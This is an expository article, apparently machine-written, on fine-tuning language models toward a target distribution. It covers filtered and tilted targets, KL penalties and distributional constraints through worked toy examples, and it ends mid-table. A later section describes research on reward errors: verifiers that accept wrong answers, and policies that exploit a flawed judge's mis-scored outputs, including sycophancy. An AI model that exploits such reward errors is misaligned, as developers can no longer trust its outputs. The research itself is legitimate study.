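# Fine-tuning language models to match a target distribution

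## Language models as probability distributions over texts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and these probabilities add up to one, so the model is a probability distribution over texts. Developers first train the model on a large body of writing and then fine-tune it, adjusting its parameters to change how it behaves. One common way is to choose a reward, a number that rates each output, and train the model to maximise it. In distribution-matching fine-tuning, developers instead specify a target distribution in advance, usually the original model's distribution reweighted to favour good outputs, and train the model to match it.

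Researchers claim that this approach resists degeneration and avoids extra computation during generation. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) point out that reward maximization often yields text that scores well on average but has lost coherence and fluency. They argue that a target chosen to lie as close as possible to the original model keeps that model's linguistic qualities. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) distinguish between methods that sample from the target by doing extra computation during generation and methods that train a new model to approximate it. Training amortizes the extra computation, because the developer does it once and every later output takes only the usual amount.

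### Scoring and sampling a text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model, the standard kind, takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. The probability of a whole text y = y₁y₂…yₙ is the product of these steps:

a(y) = a(y₁) · a(y₂ | y₁) · a(y₃ | y₁y₂) · … · a(yₙ | y₁…yₙ₋₁)

Every text ends with a special end-of-text token. The next-token probabilities sum to one at each step, so the probabilities of all complete texts also sum to one without explicit normalization. If there is a prompt, every probability is conditional on it, but the formulas here omit it.

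With this construction, sampling a text and scoring one both take little computation. To sample, one draws the first token, then the second given the first, and so on to the end; a single pass gives an exact draw from the distribution. To score a given text, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) explains that a transformer, the usual network design, computes all these probabilities in one run over the text. In reinforcement learning, a model that one can both sample and score is called a policy, with tokens as its actions and unfinished texts as its states.

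### A toy example with five outputs

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with only five possible outputs. The reference model a, the model before fine-tuning, gives them probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. A yes-or-no check v(y) returns 1 for the first three, which are correct, and 0 for the other two. Multiplying a(y) by v(y) sets the probabilities of the wrong outputs to 0. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.5, so dividing them by 0.5 gives a distribution again.

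| Output | Reference model a(y) | Check v(y) | Score a(y)·v(y) | Filtered model p(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| y₂ | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| y₃ | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| y₄ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₅ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on passing the check. Filtering doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of correct outputs, so y₂ is 2.2 times as likely as y₁ in both models.

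### The normalizing constant

Other targets have the same shape. Take the reference probability, multiply it by a non-negative weight w(y) that depends on the whole text, and call the result P(y) = a(y)·w(y). The target is then

p(y) = P(y) / Z, with Z = Σ P(y) over all texts y.

Z is the normalizing constant, the total that the scores must be divided by to become probabilities. In the toy example Z = 0.5.

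P(y) is easy to compute for any single text by scoring the text with the reference model, running the check, and multiplying the two results. One can also compare two texts without knowing Z, because Z cancels in the ratio p(y)/p(y′). Z itself is much harder to compute because it is a sum over all possible texts. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, so the sum has about 10¹⁸⁸ terms. With prompts, there is a separate Z for each prompt.

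### Why token-by-token sampling fails

Even someone who knew Z could not generate from the target in the usual way. Generation runs from left to right, while the weight applies to the finished text. To choose the next token correctly one has to know how the text is likely to turn out. Write F(s) for the average weight of the texts that the reference model would produce if it continued from the beginning s. Deng and colleagues and Dai and Du both give the exact rule, which in this notation is

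p(next token | s) = a(next token | s) · F(s + next token) / F(s).

For the empty beginning, F equals Z. For every other beginning it is a sum of the same kind, over all possible continuations.

Suppose that each output in the toy example is two tokens long, that y₁ and y₄ begin with token A, and that y₂, y₃ and y₅ begin with token B. The reference model then opens with A with probability 0.35 and with B with probability 0.65. A text that opens with A is correct with probability 0.10/0.35 ≈ 0.286, and one that opens with B with probability 0.40/0.65 ≈ 0.615. The correction therefore lowers the probability of A from 0.35 to 0.35 × 0.286 / 0.5 ≈ 0.20 and raises that of B from 0.65 to 0.80.

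Blocking, at each step, only the tokens after which no correct text is possible guarantees a correct output but can distort the probabilities. In this example, both A and B can still lead to a correct output, so blocking doesn't change the probabilities of the first token. The result is (0.35, 0.36, 0.29, 0, 0) instead of (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), and y₁ appears nearly twice as often as it should. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) makes this point in general for decoding under a grammar, where getting the conditional distribution requires weighting each token by the chance that the finished text will be valid.

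*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that computing F is #P-hard in general. This means that an efficient method for computing F would also give efficient methods for a large class of counting problems, for which none is known. The proof takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds an autoregressive model that generates m random bits. If the bits satisfy the formula, the text ends there; if not, the model generates one more token before ending. Each next-token probability is simple to compute. But the total probability of texts that end right after the m bits equals the number of solutions of the formula divided by 2ᵐ, so computing that total also gives the number of solutions. Counting the solutions is #P-hard, so computing F is too, even when the condition only fixes the length of the text.

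This is a worst-case result about models built for the proof, and some cases are easy. A condition on the opening words requires no extra computation, because generation can start from those words. If the model has bounded memory of the preceding text, as in a finite-state Markov model, exact answers for many conditions can be computed step by step. This method isn't available for modern language models, because they condition on the entire preceding text.

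Training is another way to avoid computing sums over possible continuations. An ordinary autoregressive model never computes these sums. As Dai and Du describe it, the network learns next-token probabilities that already include them. Distribution-matching fine-tuning trains a network to do the same, approximately, for the reweighted distribution, though for some targets no good approximation exists.

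### Importance sampling

Since draws from p are unavailable, training has to make do with draws from some other distribution q, often the reference model. Importance sampling corrects for the difference:

E_p[f(y)] = E_q[ (p(y)/q(y)) · f(y) ]

The formula averages over samples from q, weighting each sample by its probability under the target p divided by its probability under q. It requires q to give nonzero probability to every text that p can produce.

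Averaging P(y)/q(y), rather than p(y)/q(y), over samples from q gives an estimate of the normalizing constant Z. When q is the reference model and the target is the filtered model, this ratio is v(y), so the estimate of Z is the share of samples that pass the check. Suppose 100 draws from the toy reference model match the expected counts of 10, 22, 18, 25 and 25. Fifty pass, so the estimate of Z is 0.5, and the estimate of p(y₂) is 22/50 = 0.44. Dividing by the sum of the weights, here 50, is called self-normalized importance sampling, and it removes the need to know Z beforehand. The estimate is biased at any finite sample size, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

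The method wastes most of its samples when q rarely produces texts that are likely under p. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*, studied random strings of 30 binary digits that had to contain a given pattern. For their longer patterns, only about one uniformly random string in a thousand contains the pattern, so if q were uniform, the other 999 samples would have weight zero.

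### Two directions of KL divergence

Training a policy π toward p requires a measure of how far apart they are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, whose value depends on the order of its arguments.

Forward KL: KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y)/π(y) )

Reverse KL: KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y)/p(y) )

Forward KL is large when the policy assigns very low probability to outputs that are likely under the target, and reverse KL is large when the policy produces outputs that have little or no probability under the target. Both are nonnegative, and each is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

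At the start of fine-tuning the policy is the reference model itself. In the toy example the filtered model gives each correct output exactly twice its reference probability, so every term of the forward KL contains log 2:

KL(p‖a) = (0.20 + 0.44 + 0.36) · log 2 = log 2 ≈ 0.69

(with natural logarithms). Dymetman shows that for any yes-or-no check, this value is −log Z, where Z is the reference model's rate of correct outputs. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(a‖p), is infinite because the reference model gives y₄ a probability of 0.25 and the filtered model gives it zero, so the sum contains 0.25 · log(0.25/0).

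A policy that always answers y₁ instead has a finite reverse KL, log(1/0.20) ≈ 1.61, because it never produces a wrong output. Its forward KL is infinite because it gives no probability to y₂ and y₃.

A standard language model gives every text nonzero probability, including wrong ones, so its reverse KL to a filtered model is infinite throughout training and can't be used to compare policies. Forward KL stays finite. To use reverse KL, one has to soften the target so that wrong outputs keep a little probability.

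### The plain policy gradient

The baseline for comparison is reward maximization in its simplest form. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, raises the expected reward by following its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters:

∇ E_π[r(y)] = E_π[ r(y) · ∇ log π(y) ]

The method samples outputs from the current policy and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. It doesn't require the gradient of the reward, so the reward can be any program that returns a number, such as a set of unit tests.

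With the yes-or-no check as reward, the toy reference model scores 0.5 on average and the filtered model scores 1. Every other policy that puts all its probability on the three correct outputs also scores 1, including the one that always answers y₁. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy. Since all these policies score the same, the objective doesn't favour the varied one over the repetitive one. Which of them training reaches depends on the starting point and on which outputs are sampled.

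Maximizing a reward is different from reproducing a target distribution, even when the reward is P(y), the score that defines the target. In the toy example, the filtered model would get an average reward of 0.18, while a policy that always answered y₂ would get 0.22.

### Origins

Models that score whole texts without normalizing are older than neural language models. In *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999) modelled the probability of a sentence directly from its features, which could be any computable properties. To find useful features, they used a parser to compare real text with text generated by a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Later work placed these models in the broader class of energy-based models, where a function E(y) scores a complete text and P(y) = exp(−E(y)), so lower energy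 means higher probability. Deng and colleagues multiplied a fixed language model by a factor of this kind, trained to separate human from machine text, and trace this form to 2001 work by Rosenfeld and others.

In 2019, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman treated sampling from such a model as a training problem. In their first paper that year, they multiplied an autoregressive model by a factor built from global features of the text, drew samples from the product by slow but exact rejection sampling, and trained a second autoregressive model on those samples. Their follow-up, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019), reports that with only 500 training strings, the second model produced the required pattern about 225 times as often as the first, on average across settings. With 20,000 strings, the first model had already learned the pattern, and the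 second no longer had an advantage.

Rejection sampling needs an upper bound on the ratio between the target's score and the proposal's probability, and no usable bound is available for many targets. The follow-up paper removed this requirement by introducing distributional policy gradients, a method related to REINFORCE that lowers the forward KL without sampling from the target. It treated obtaining a sampler from an unnormalized score as a reinforcement learning problem in which the goal is to sample rather than to optimize.

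## Defining the target distribution

The two most common targets differ in how they treat low-scoring outputs. The filtered model removes every output that fails a yes-or-no check. The tilted distribution makes low-scoring outputs less likely without removing them, and it also works with graded rewards, such as a rating of helpfulness. Both weight each output by its own score, so they can't enforce a requirement on the outputs as a group, such as that half of them have some property, without an additional construction.

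### The filtered model

Let A be the reference model's rate of correct outputs, which is 0.5 in the toy example. The filtered model is

p*(y) = a(y) · v(y) / A.

Besides preserving the ratios between correct outputs, it is the closest to the reference model of all distributions that produce only correct outputs, as Dymetman proves. Take any such distribution q. On every output that q can produce, a(y) = A · p*(y), and substituting this into the KL divergence gives

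KL(q‖a) = KL(q‖p*) + log(1/A).

The last term is the same for every q, and the term before it is zero only when q is the filtered model. Any other way of dividing the probability among correct outputs therefore puts the policy further from the reference model. In the toy example, the divergence is 0.69 for the filtered model, 0.75 for an even split over the three correct outputs, and 2.30 for a policy that always outputs y₁.

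*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proposes this distribution as the target for training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as formal proofs. Each prompt then has its own filtered model, which diverges more from the original model when the prompt is harder. At a success rate of 2%, the divergence is log 50 ≈ 3.9.

### The tilted distribution

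For a reward r(y) that can take any value, the tilted distribution is

p_β(y) = a(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z_β, with Z_β = Σ a(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

One extra unit of reward multiplies an output's weight by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 148 at β = 0.2. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the distribution unchanged, because it multiplies every weight and Z_β by the same factor. If rewards are finite, every output the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability.

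*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives one reason for using the exponential. Suppose that r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text y is inoffensive, so that exp(r(y)) is the probability itself. With the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)) as the likelihood, Bayes' rule shows that the tilted distribution at β = 1 is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If the probability is always 0 or 1, this is the filtered model. Bayes' rule with a different likelihood also defines posteriors over hidden reasoning.

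### KL-penalized reward maximization

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts people prefer, and then fine-tune the language model to maximize

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖a).

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. No target distribution appears in the formula, but there is one. To find it, write out the reverse KL from the policy to the tilted distribution:

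KL(π‖p_β) = E_π[ log π(y) − log a(y) − r(y)/β + log Z_β ]

= KL(π‖a) − E_π[r(y)]/β + log Z_β

= log Z_β − J(π)/β.

Rearranging gives

J(π) = β · [ log Z_β − KL(π‖p_β) ].

Since Z_β doesn't depend on the policy, maximizing J is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to the tilted distribution. The best possible policy is the tilted distribution itself, with J = β · log Z_β. Any other policy falls short of that maximum by β times its reverse KL to the tilted distribution. The equivalence also holds when the policy is restricted to a particular set, such as the distributions a given network can represent.

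The toy example at β = 0.5, with the check as the reward, shows the difference from plain reward maximization:

| Policy | Average reward | KL(π‖a) | J(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always y₁ | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.15 |
| Filtered model | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

Without the penalty, the filtered model and the policy that always answers y₁ both score 1. The penalty lowers the score of the policy that always answers y₁ below that of the untrained model. It also puts the filtered model slightly below the tilted distribution, because at this β the last 12 percentage points of accuracy increase the divergence penalty more than they increase the reward.

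Researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered the exponential form. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces it to control theory, where Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) derived it independently, and to Ziebart's 2010 work on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

### What an explicit target adds

The usual KL-penalized objective already matches a distribution, but it fixes both the target, which is a tilted distribution, and the divergence, which is the reverse KL. Writing the target down first lets developers choose the target and the method of approaching it separately. If they choose the same target and divergence as the usual objective, the optimum is the same, because the two objectives differ only by a constant and a factor. Go and colleagues' method uses this separation to combine any target whose score a developer can compute with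 any of a broad family of divergences. For instance, a developer can train directly toward the filtered model, which the reverse KL rules out because the divergence is infinite.

A developer can also keep the tilted target and change only the divergence. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fits the target by minimizing forward KL with ordinary supervised training. The method draws samples from the reference model once and multiplies each sample's loss by exp(r(y)/β)/Z_β. In the toy example at β = 0.5, the weight is 1.76 for a correct sample and 0.24 for a wrong one.

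Other weights lead to other targets, even when the training code looks the same. With samples from the reference model and weights w(y), supervised training fits the distribution proportional to a(y)·w(y). Keeping only the correct samples therefore fits the filtered model, not the tilted distribution that KL-penalized training approaches at a fixed β. More data doesn't close the gap between the two, which in the toy example at β = 0.5 is the difference between 0.65 and 0.72 in the table. A developer who wants only correct outputs may still prefer the filtered model.

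Korbak and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that divergence minimization explains the success of the standard recipe. They argue that reward maximization without a KL penalty makes language models degenerate, while forward-KL methods, which are not equivalent to reward maximization, get results comparable to KL-penalized training. Their account gives little guidance on practical choices such as the value of β, as they acknowledge. They also make a more practical distinction between two kinds of failure: the target may not describe what people want, or the trained model may not approximate the target well.

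### From the tilted distribution to the filtered model

With a yes-or-no check as the reward, every correct output gets the same factor exp(1/β) and every wrong output gets a factor of 1. The tilted distribution therefore changes the total probability of correct outputs, which becomes

μ = A · exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A · exp(1/β)),

and leaves the ratios among them alone. For A = 0.5 this simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)). The table gives the tilted distributions for three values of β, with the filtered model as the limit.

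| β | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | y₅ | Share correct | KL(p*‖p_β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.388 | 0.317 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.358 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| → 0 | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Kruszewski and colleagues proved that each output's probability converges to its value under the filtered model as β falls to zero. Dymetman added that the forward KL in the last column also goes to zero. The reverse KL, KL(p_β‖p*), is infinite for every β above zero.

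The table depends on A, so the same β means different things for different models. In his May 2026 paper on binary rewards, Dymetman suggests starting from the required rate of correct outputs, μ, and solving for β:

β = 1 / [ log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A)/A ) ].

To give correct outputs 90% of the time, a reference model that is right 10% of the time needs β ≈ 0.228, and one that is right half the time needs β ≈ 0.455. A model that is already right 90% of the time needs no tilt, which corresponds to an infinite β. To use the formula, a developer first has to estimate the reference model's accuracy, A, from samples.

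The formula also matters within a single training run, because A varies between prompts while developers usually use the same β for all of them. At β = 0.5, the target for a prompt with a 50% success rate is 88% correct. For a prompt with a 1% success rate, the target is about 7%, so a policy that matched it perfectly would still usually fail. With the filtered model as the target, both figures would be 100%.

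### Related targets

Several other distributions resemble these two, and papers sometimes discuss them together. In the toy example they come out quite differently:

| Target | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | y₅ | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional to reward | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sharpened, α = 2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
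| Best of 2 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

**Proportional to reward.** This target has no reference model:

p(y) ∝ R(y), for a non-negative reward R.

Setting R(y) = exp(r(y)/β) gives the tilted distribution for a uniform reference model, which is the optimum in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. This target suits problems where every object that passes a check is equally acceptable. For text, only the reward can separate fluent sentences from gibberish. If the check only requires that a text contain a certain word, almost all strings that pass are gibberish, and the target makes each of them as likely as a fluent sentence containing that word.

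**The sharpened distribution.** This target, which some papers call the power distribution, has no external reward:

p(y) ∝ a(y)^α, with α > 1.

The power distribution, proportional to a(y)^α, concentrates on the reference model's most likely text as α grows. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) identifies it as a tilted distribution whose reward is the reference model's own log-probability. Substituting log a(y) for r(y) in the tilted formula gives a(y)^(1+1/β), so α = 1 + 1/β.

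Sharpening helps only if correct texts tend to be more probable than incorrect ones. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures this as the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of incorrect answers. In the toy example, each wrong output is more likely than any correct one, so this gap is negative and sharpening lowers the share of correct outputs from 0.50 to 0.42.

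*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) explains that sharpening also differs from lowering the sampling temperature, because temperature acts on each token separately while the exponent α applies to the whole text. In the two-token version of the toy example, y₁ and y₄ begin with A and the others begin with B. Sharpening with α = 2 keeps y₄ and y₅ equally likely, at 0.29 each. Sampling at temperature 0.5, which squares and renormalizes the probabilities at each token, gives y₄ a probability of 0.19 and y₅ a probability of 0.34.

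The sharpened distribution has a mixed record as a training target. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) fine-tuned a model that matched it much more closely than existing sampling methods do. The gains were still noisy and limited to certain models and tasks, which suggests that the problem was the target. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for sharpening was highly unstable in 3-billion-parameter models, although sharpening during generation could compete with training on a task reward.

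**Best-of-n.** Here one draws n samples from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If no two outputs have the same reward,

p(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

where F(y) is the probability that a single sample scores at most r(y), and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly less. For continuous rewards, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the weight relative to the reference model as n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. Two differences from the tilted distribution follow. The weight depends only on how an output ranks, so stretching the reward scale has no effect. It also never exceeds n, while exp(r(y)/β) has no such limit.

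The two families still overlap. The best-of-n weight is proportional to exp((n − 1) · log F(y)), so best-of-n is a tilted distribution with log F(y) as its reward and β = 1/(n − 1). If the reward is a yes-or-no check and ties are broken at random, best-of-n is also a tilted distribution with the original reward. In the toy example, best of 2 gives 75% correct outputs, the same distribution as a tilt with β ≈ 0.91.

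### When the reward is wrong

Errors in the reward carry over into the target distribution, and a policy that matches the target exactly will reproduce them. The target can also be too narrow, even when the reward is accurate.

Suppose the check in the toy example wrongly accepts y₄. The accepted outputs now have a total reference probability of 0.75, so the filtered model gives y₄ a probability of 0.25/0.75 = 0.33. The filtered model is correct with probability 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the reference model. Lowering β doesn't reduce the remaining error. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) points out that wrongly accepted answers keep their original share of the accepted set at every β, because the tilt multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers by the same factor.

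They then tested whether real training behaves this way, using a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that learned single-digit multiplication on 64 prompts. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the accepted probability was on wrong answers, averaged over prompts. Training on the verifier's reward alone, with no KL penalty, lowered this share to 2.5% when the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one prompt. When it accepted the same wrong answer on every prompt, the share averaged 16% and varied widely between runs. Under GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, the share in this second case rose by 66 percentage points. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so rejecting an answer on one prompt also makes it less likely on the others, and accepting it makes it more likely.

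A KL penalty brought the model back toward the composition that the theory predicts. In the one-prompt case, setting β = 0.3 returned the wrong answers to their original share, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. Part of the drop probably comes from rejected answers, which keep some probability at any β above zero. Even so, Li and colleagues show that training can produce a more accurate model by missing a faulty target than by approaching it. The model is tiny and the researchers planted the errors, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown.

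Graded rewards allow a worse outcome, because a bad text can score higher than every good one. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a model that produces bad outputs with a small probability ε. The judge, an automated substitute for expert ratings, scores good outputs 0 and bad ones γ > 0. The tilted distribution then produces bad outputs with probability

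ε · exp(γ/β) / (1 − ε + ε · exp(γ/β)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, wrongly scored outputs make up about 3% of the target at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and over 99% at β = 0.1. Their share approaches 100% as β falls, whereas in the yes-or-no case they are a fixed share of the accepted outputs. Testing the judge on ordinary samples does little to reveal this problem, because 99% of them are good outputs that it scores correctly.

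Better optimization can't repair this, so Dandapanthula and colleagues correct the judge, and with it the target, before training begins. They ask experts to label outputs that a tilted model might favour. To choose these outputs, they consider all rewards within a set distance of the judge's, find the highest probability that each output reaches under any of the resulting tilted distributions, and sample in proportion to that probability. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs, which are equally likely and together make up 1% of the reference model's samples. If the tilt is strong enough, their bound guarantees that about 1,500 labels chosen this way find all 100 with 95% probability, whereas 7,000 labels on samples from the reference model would miss about half of them. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with these samples reduced exploitation of its errors,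 but using samples from the reference model did not. The method assumes that the true reward lies close to the judge's, which developers usually can't verify.

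## Requirements on the whole output distribution

Some requirements, called distributional constraints, apply to a model's outputs taken together. For example, a developer may want half of the biographies that a model writes to be about women. This requirement only sets the proportion across many biographies, so no single biography can satisfy or break it.

### Rewards, prompts and balanced data

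Suppose a developer adds a bonus b to the reward of every biography about a woman and trains the model to maximize the average reward. If a share s of the biographies are about women, the bonus adds s·b to the average. The best share is 100% when b is positive and 0% when b is negative. When b is zero, every share scores the same, so no value of b makes 50% the best share.

With a KL penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution, and the share of outputs about women rises smoothly with the bonus. At β = 1, a bonus of ln(0.926/0.074) ≈ 2.53 raises the share from 7.4% in the reference model to 50%. The same bonus would raise a share of 18% to 73%. A fixed reward can therefore produce the required share, but the developer must first calculate the bonus from the reference model's statistics. The other option is a reward that changes during training with the policy's current share.

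Stating the share in the prompt is simpler, but each output comes from a separate run, so the model can't check its earlier outputs. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) describes a test in which five models each wrote 1,000 short descriptions of people, with instructions to make 50.5% of them female. Four models made at least 96.9% of their descriptions female, and only DeepSeek came close to the target, with 48.1%.

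In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) tested four small Qwen and Llama models on prompts about 39 occupations. When the prompt stated a fifty-fifty gender target, the models missed it by 20 to 41 percentage points on average. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, missed by 50 points in every model, the largest possible error for an even target. Supervised fine-tuning on examples with the required mix missed by only 5 to 9 points. The paper's method puts a special token for the attribute before each text and trains the probabilities of these tokens toward the required shares. It beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of eight comparisons when the target was real-world gender shares, but in only four of eight when the target was an even split.

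A model fine-tuned on balanced examples also learns whatever else distinguishes those examples from its own writing. The required share doesn't limit how far the model moves from its original distribution.

### The closest distribution that meets the requirements

Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), the method of Khalifa and colleagues, makes closeness to the reference model part of the target. Each requirement fixes the average of a feature φᵢ(y), a number that a program can compute from any finished text:

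E_p[φᵢ(y)] = mᵢ.

For the biographies, φ(y) is 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and m = 0.5. Setting m = 1 for a yes-or-no feature requires every text to have that feature, as in the filtered model. A feature can also be a graded score, such as a classifier's output.

Many distributions meet such requirements, including one that produces only two texts, one about a woman and one about a man, equally often. From these distributions, GDC selects the distribution p with the smallest KL(p‖a).

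Khalifa and colleagues take the solution from a theorem by Csiszár and Shields (2004). If at least one distribution meets all the requirements, exactly one of those that do is closest to the reference model. When the requirements don't rule out any output completely, it has the form

p(y) = a(y) · exp( λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λₖφₖ(y) ) / Z,

with one coefficient λᵢ for each requirement. When they do rule out some outputs, those outputs get probability zero and the formula applies to the rest. Every distribution c that meets the requirements also satisfies the Pythagorean identity:

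KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a).

The identity is named after the Pythagorean theorem, with KL divergences in place of squared lengths. It follows from the exponential form, which gives log(p(y)/a(y)) = Σλᵢφᵢ(y) − log Z. The average of this log ratio is Σλᵢmᵢ − log Z under every distribution c that meets the requirements, including p. The average equals KL(c‖a) − KL(c‖p) under c and KL(p‖a) under p, so these two expressions are equal. Uniqueness follows by the same argument as for the filtered model.

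According to *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025), for the coefficients to be finite, the required averages must lie strictly inside the range that reweighting the reference model can reach. For a single yes-or-no feature, the required share can be anything above 0% and below 100%. As the required share approaches 100%, λ grows without limit and the target approaches the filtered model. Some combinations of requirements have no solution, such as 60% artists and 60% scientists when no text can count as both.

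Once the coefficients λᵢ are known, the target is a tilted distribution with reward Σλᵢφᵢ(y) and β = 1. The 2.53 bonus in the biography example is one such coefficient.

### The toy example with a quota

Suppose that every output must be correct and that y₁ must have probability 0.5. The filtered model already meets the first requirement and gives y₁ a probability of 0.20. The coefficient for y₁ has to satisfy

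0.20 · exp(λ) / (0.20 · exp(λ) + 0.80) = 0.5,

so exp(λ) = 4 and λ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Multiplying the probability of y₁ by 4 and renormalizing gives the target (0.5, 0.275, 0.225, 0, 0). The outputs y₂ and y₃ share the other half in their original ratio of 22 to 18.

The distribution (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) also meets both requirements. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.22, compared with 0.92 for the target. By the Pythagorean identity, the difference of 0.30 is the distribution's KL divergence from the target.

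Developers can add requirements later. Khalifa and colleagues show that finding the distribution closest to the first target that meets both the old and new requirements gives the same result as imposing them all on the reference model at once. They also state that the old coefficients stay the same, but this isn't true in general. If the toy example also requires probability 0.4 for y₂, the target becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0), and the coefficient for y₁ rises from ln 4 to ln 9.

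When the requirements only fix the shares of categories that don't overlap, the solution can be calculated directly. Each category's total probability is scaled to its required share, and the outputs within it keep their relative probabilities. For example, a developer could sample biographies from the reference model, keep equal numbers about women and men, and fine-tune on those. Graded scores and overlapping features, such as being about a woman and being about a scientist, generally require a numerical search for the coefficients.

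### Finding the coefficients

GDC's search uses self-normalized importance sampling:

1. Draw N texts from the reference model and compute their features.
2. Give each text yⱼ the weight wⱼ(λ) = exp(Σλᵢφᵢ(yⱼ)).
3. Estimate each feature's average under the target as Σⱼ wⱼ(λ)φᵢ(yⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(λ).
4. Adjust λ by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between the estimated and required averages.

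The search needs no new texts after the first step, because the estimate is a formula in λ. In the toy example, the 100 draws used earlier contain 50 correct outputs, 10 of which are y₁. The estimated share of y₁ among correct outputs is 10·exp(λ) / (10·exp(λ) + 40). It is 0.2 at λ = 0 and reaches 0.5 at λ = ln 4.

Squared error makes the search slow for rare features because its gradient contains the feature's variance as a factor, which is close to zero when almost no text has the feature. The GDC software library *disco* (Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman, 2023) instead minimizes the forward KL from the exact target to the current estimate. The gradient is then the current average minus the required one. At the start of the toy search, its size is 0.3, compared with 0.096 for squared error. Smith and colleagues solve the same problem by maximizing Σλᵢmᵢ − log Z, which is concave, so the search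 can't get stuck at a local maximum.

Reweighting can raise a feature's share only if the samples contain that feature. If 1.5% of biographies are about scientists, 20,000 samples include about 300 such biographies. A feature that occurs once in 100,000 texts would probably not appear at all. Many simultaneous requirements cause a similar problem. In Smith and colleagues' simulations, the search usually had no solution beyond 30 requirements, even with 100,000 samples.

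### Gender and topic balance in GPT-2 biographies

In 2020, Khalifa and colleagues tested GDC on GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model they had first fine-tuned on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. They used a rule based on pronouns to identify biographies of women, and word lists to identify four groups of professions. Before GDC, the model wrote about women only 7.4% of the time, although Khalifa and colleagues cite about 18.6% for English Wikipedia.

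| Experiment | Feature | Start | Required | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
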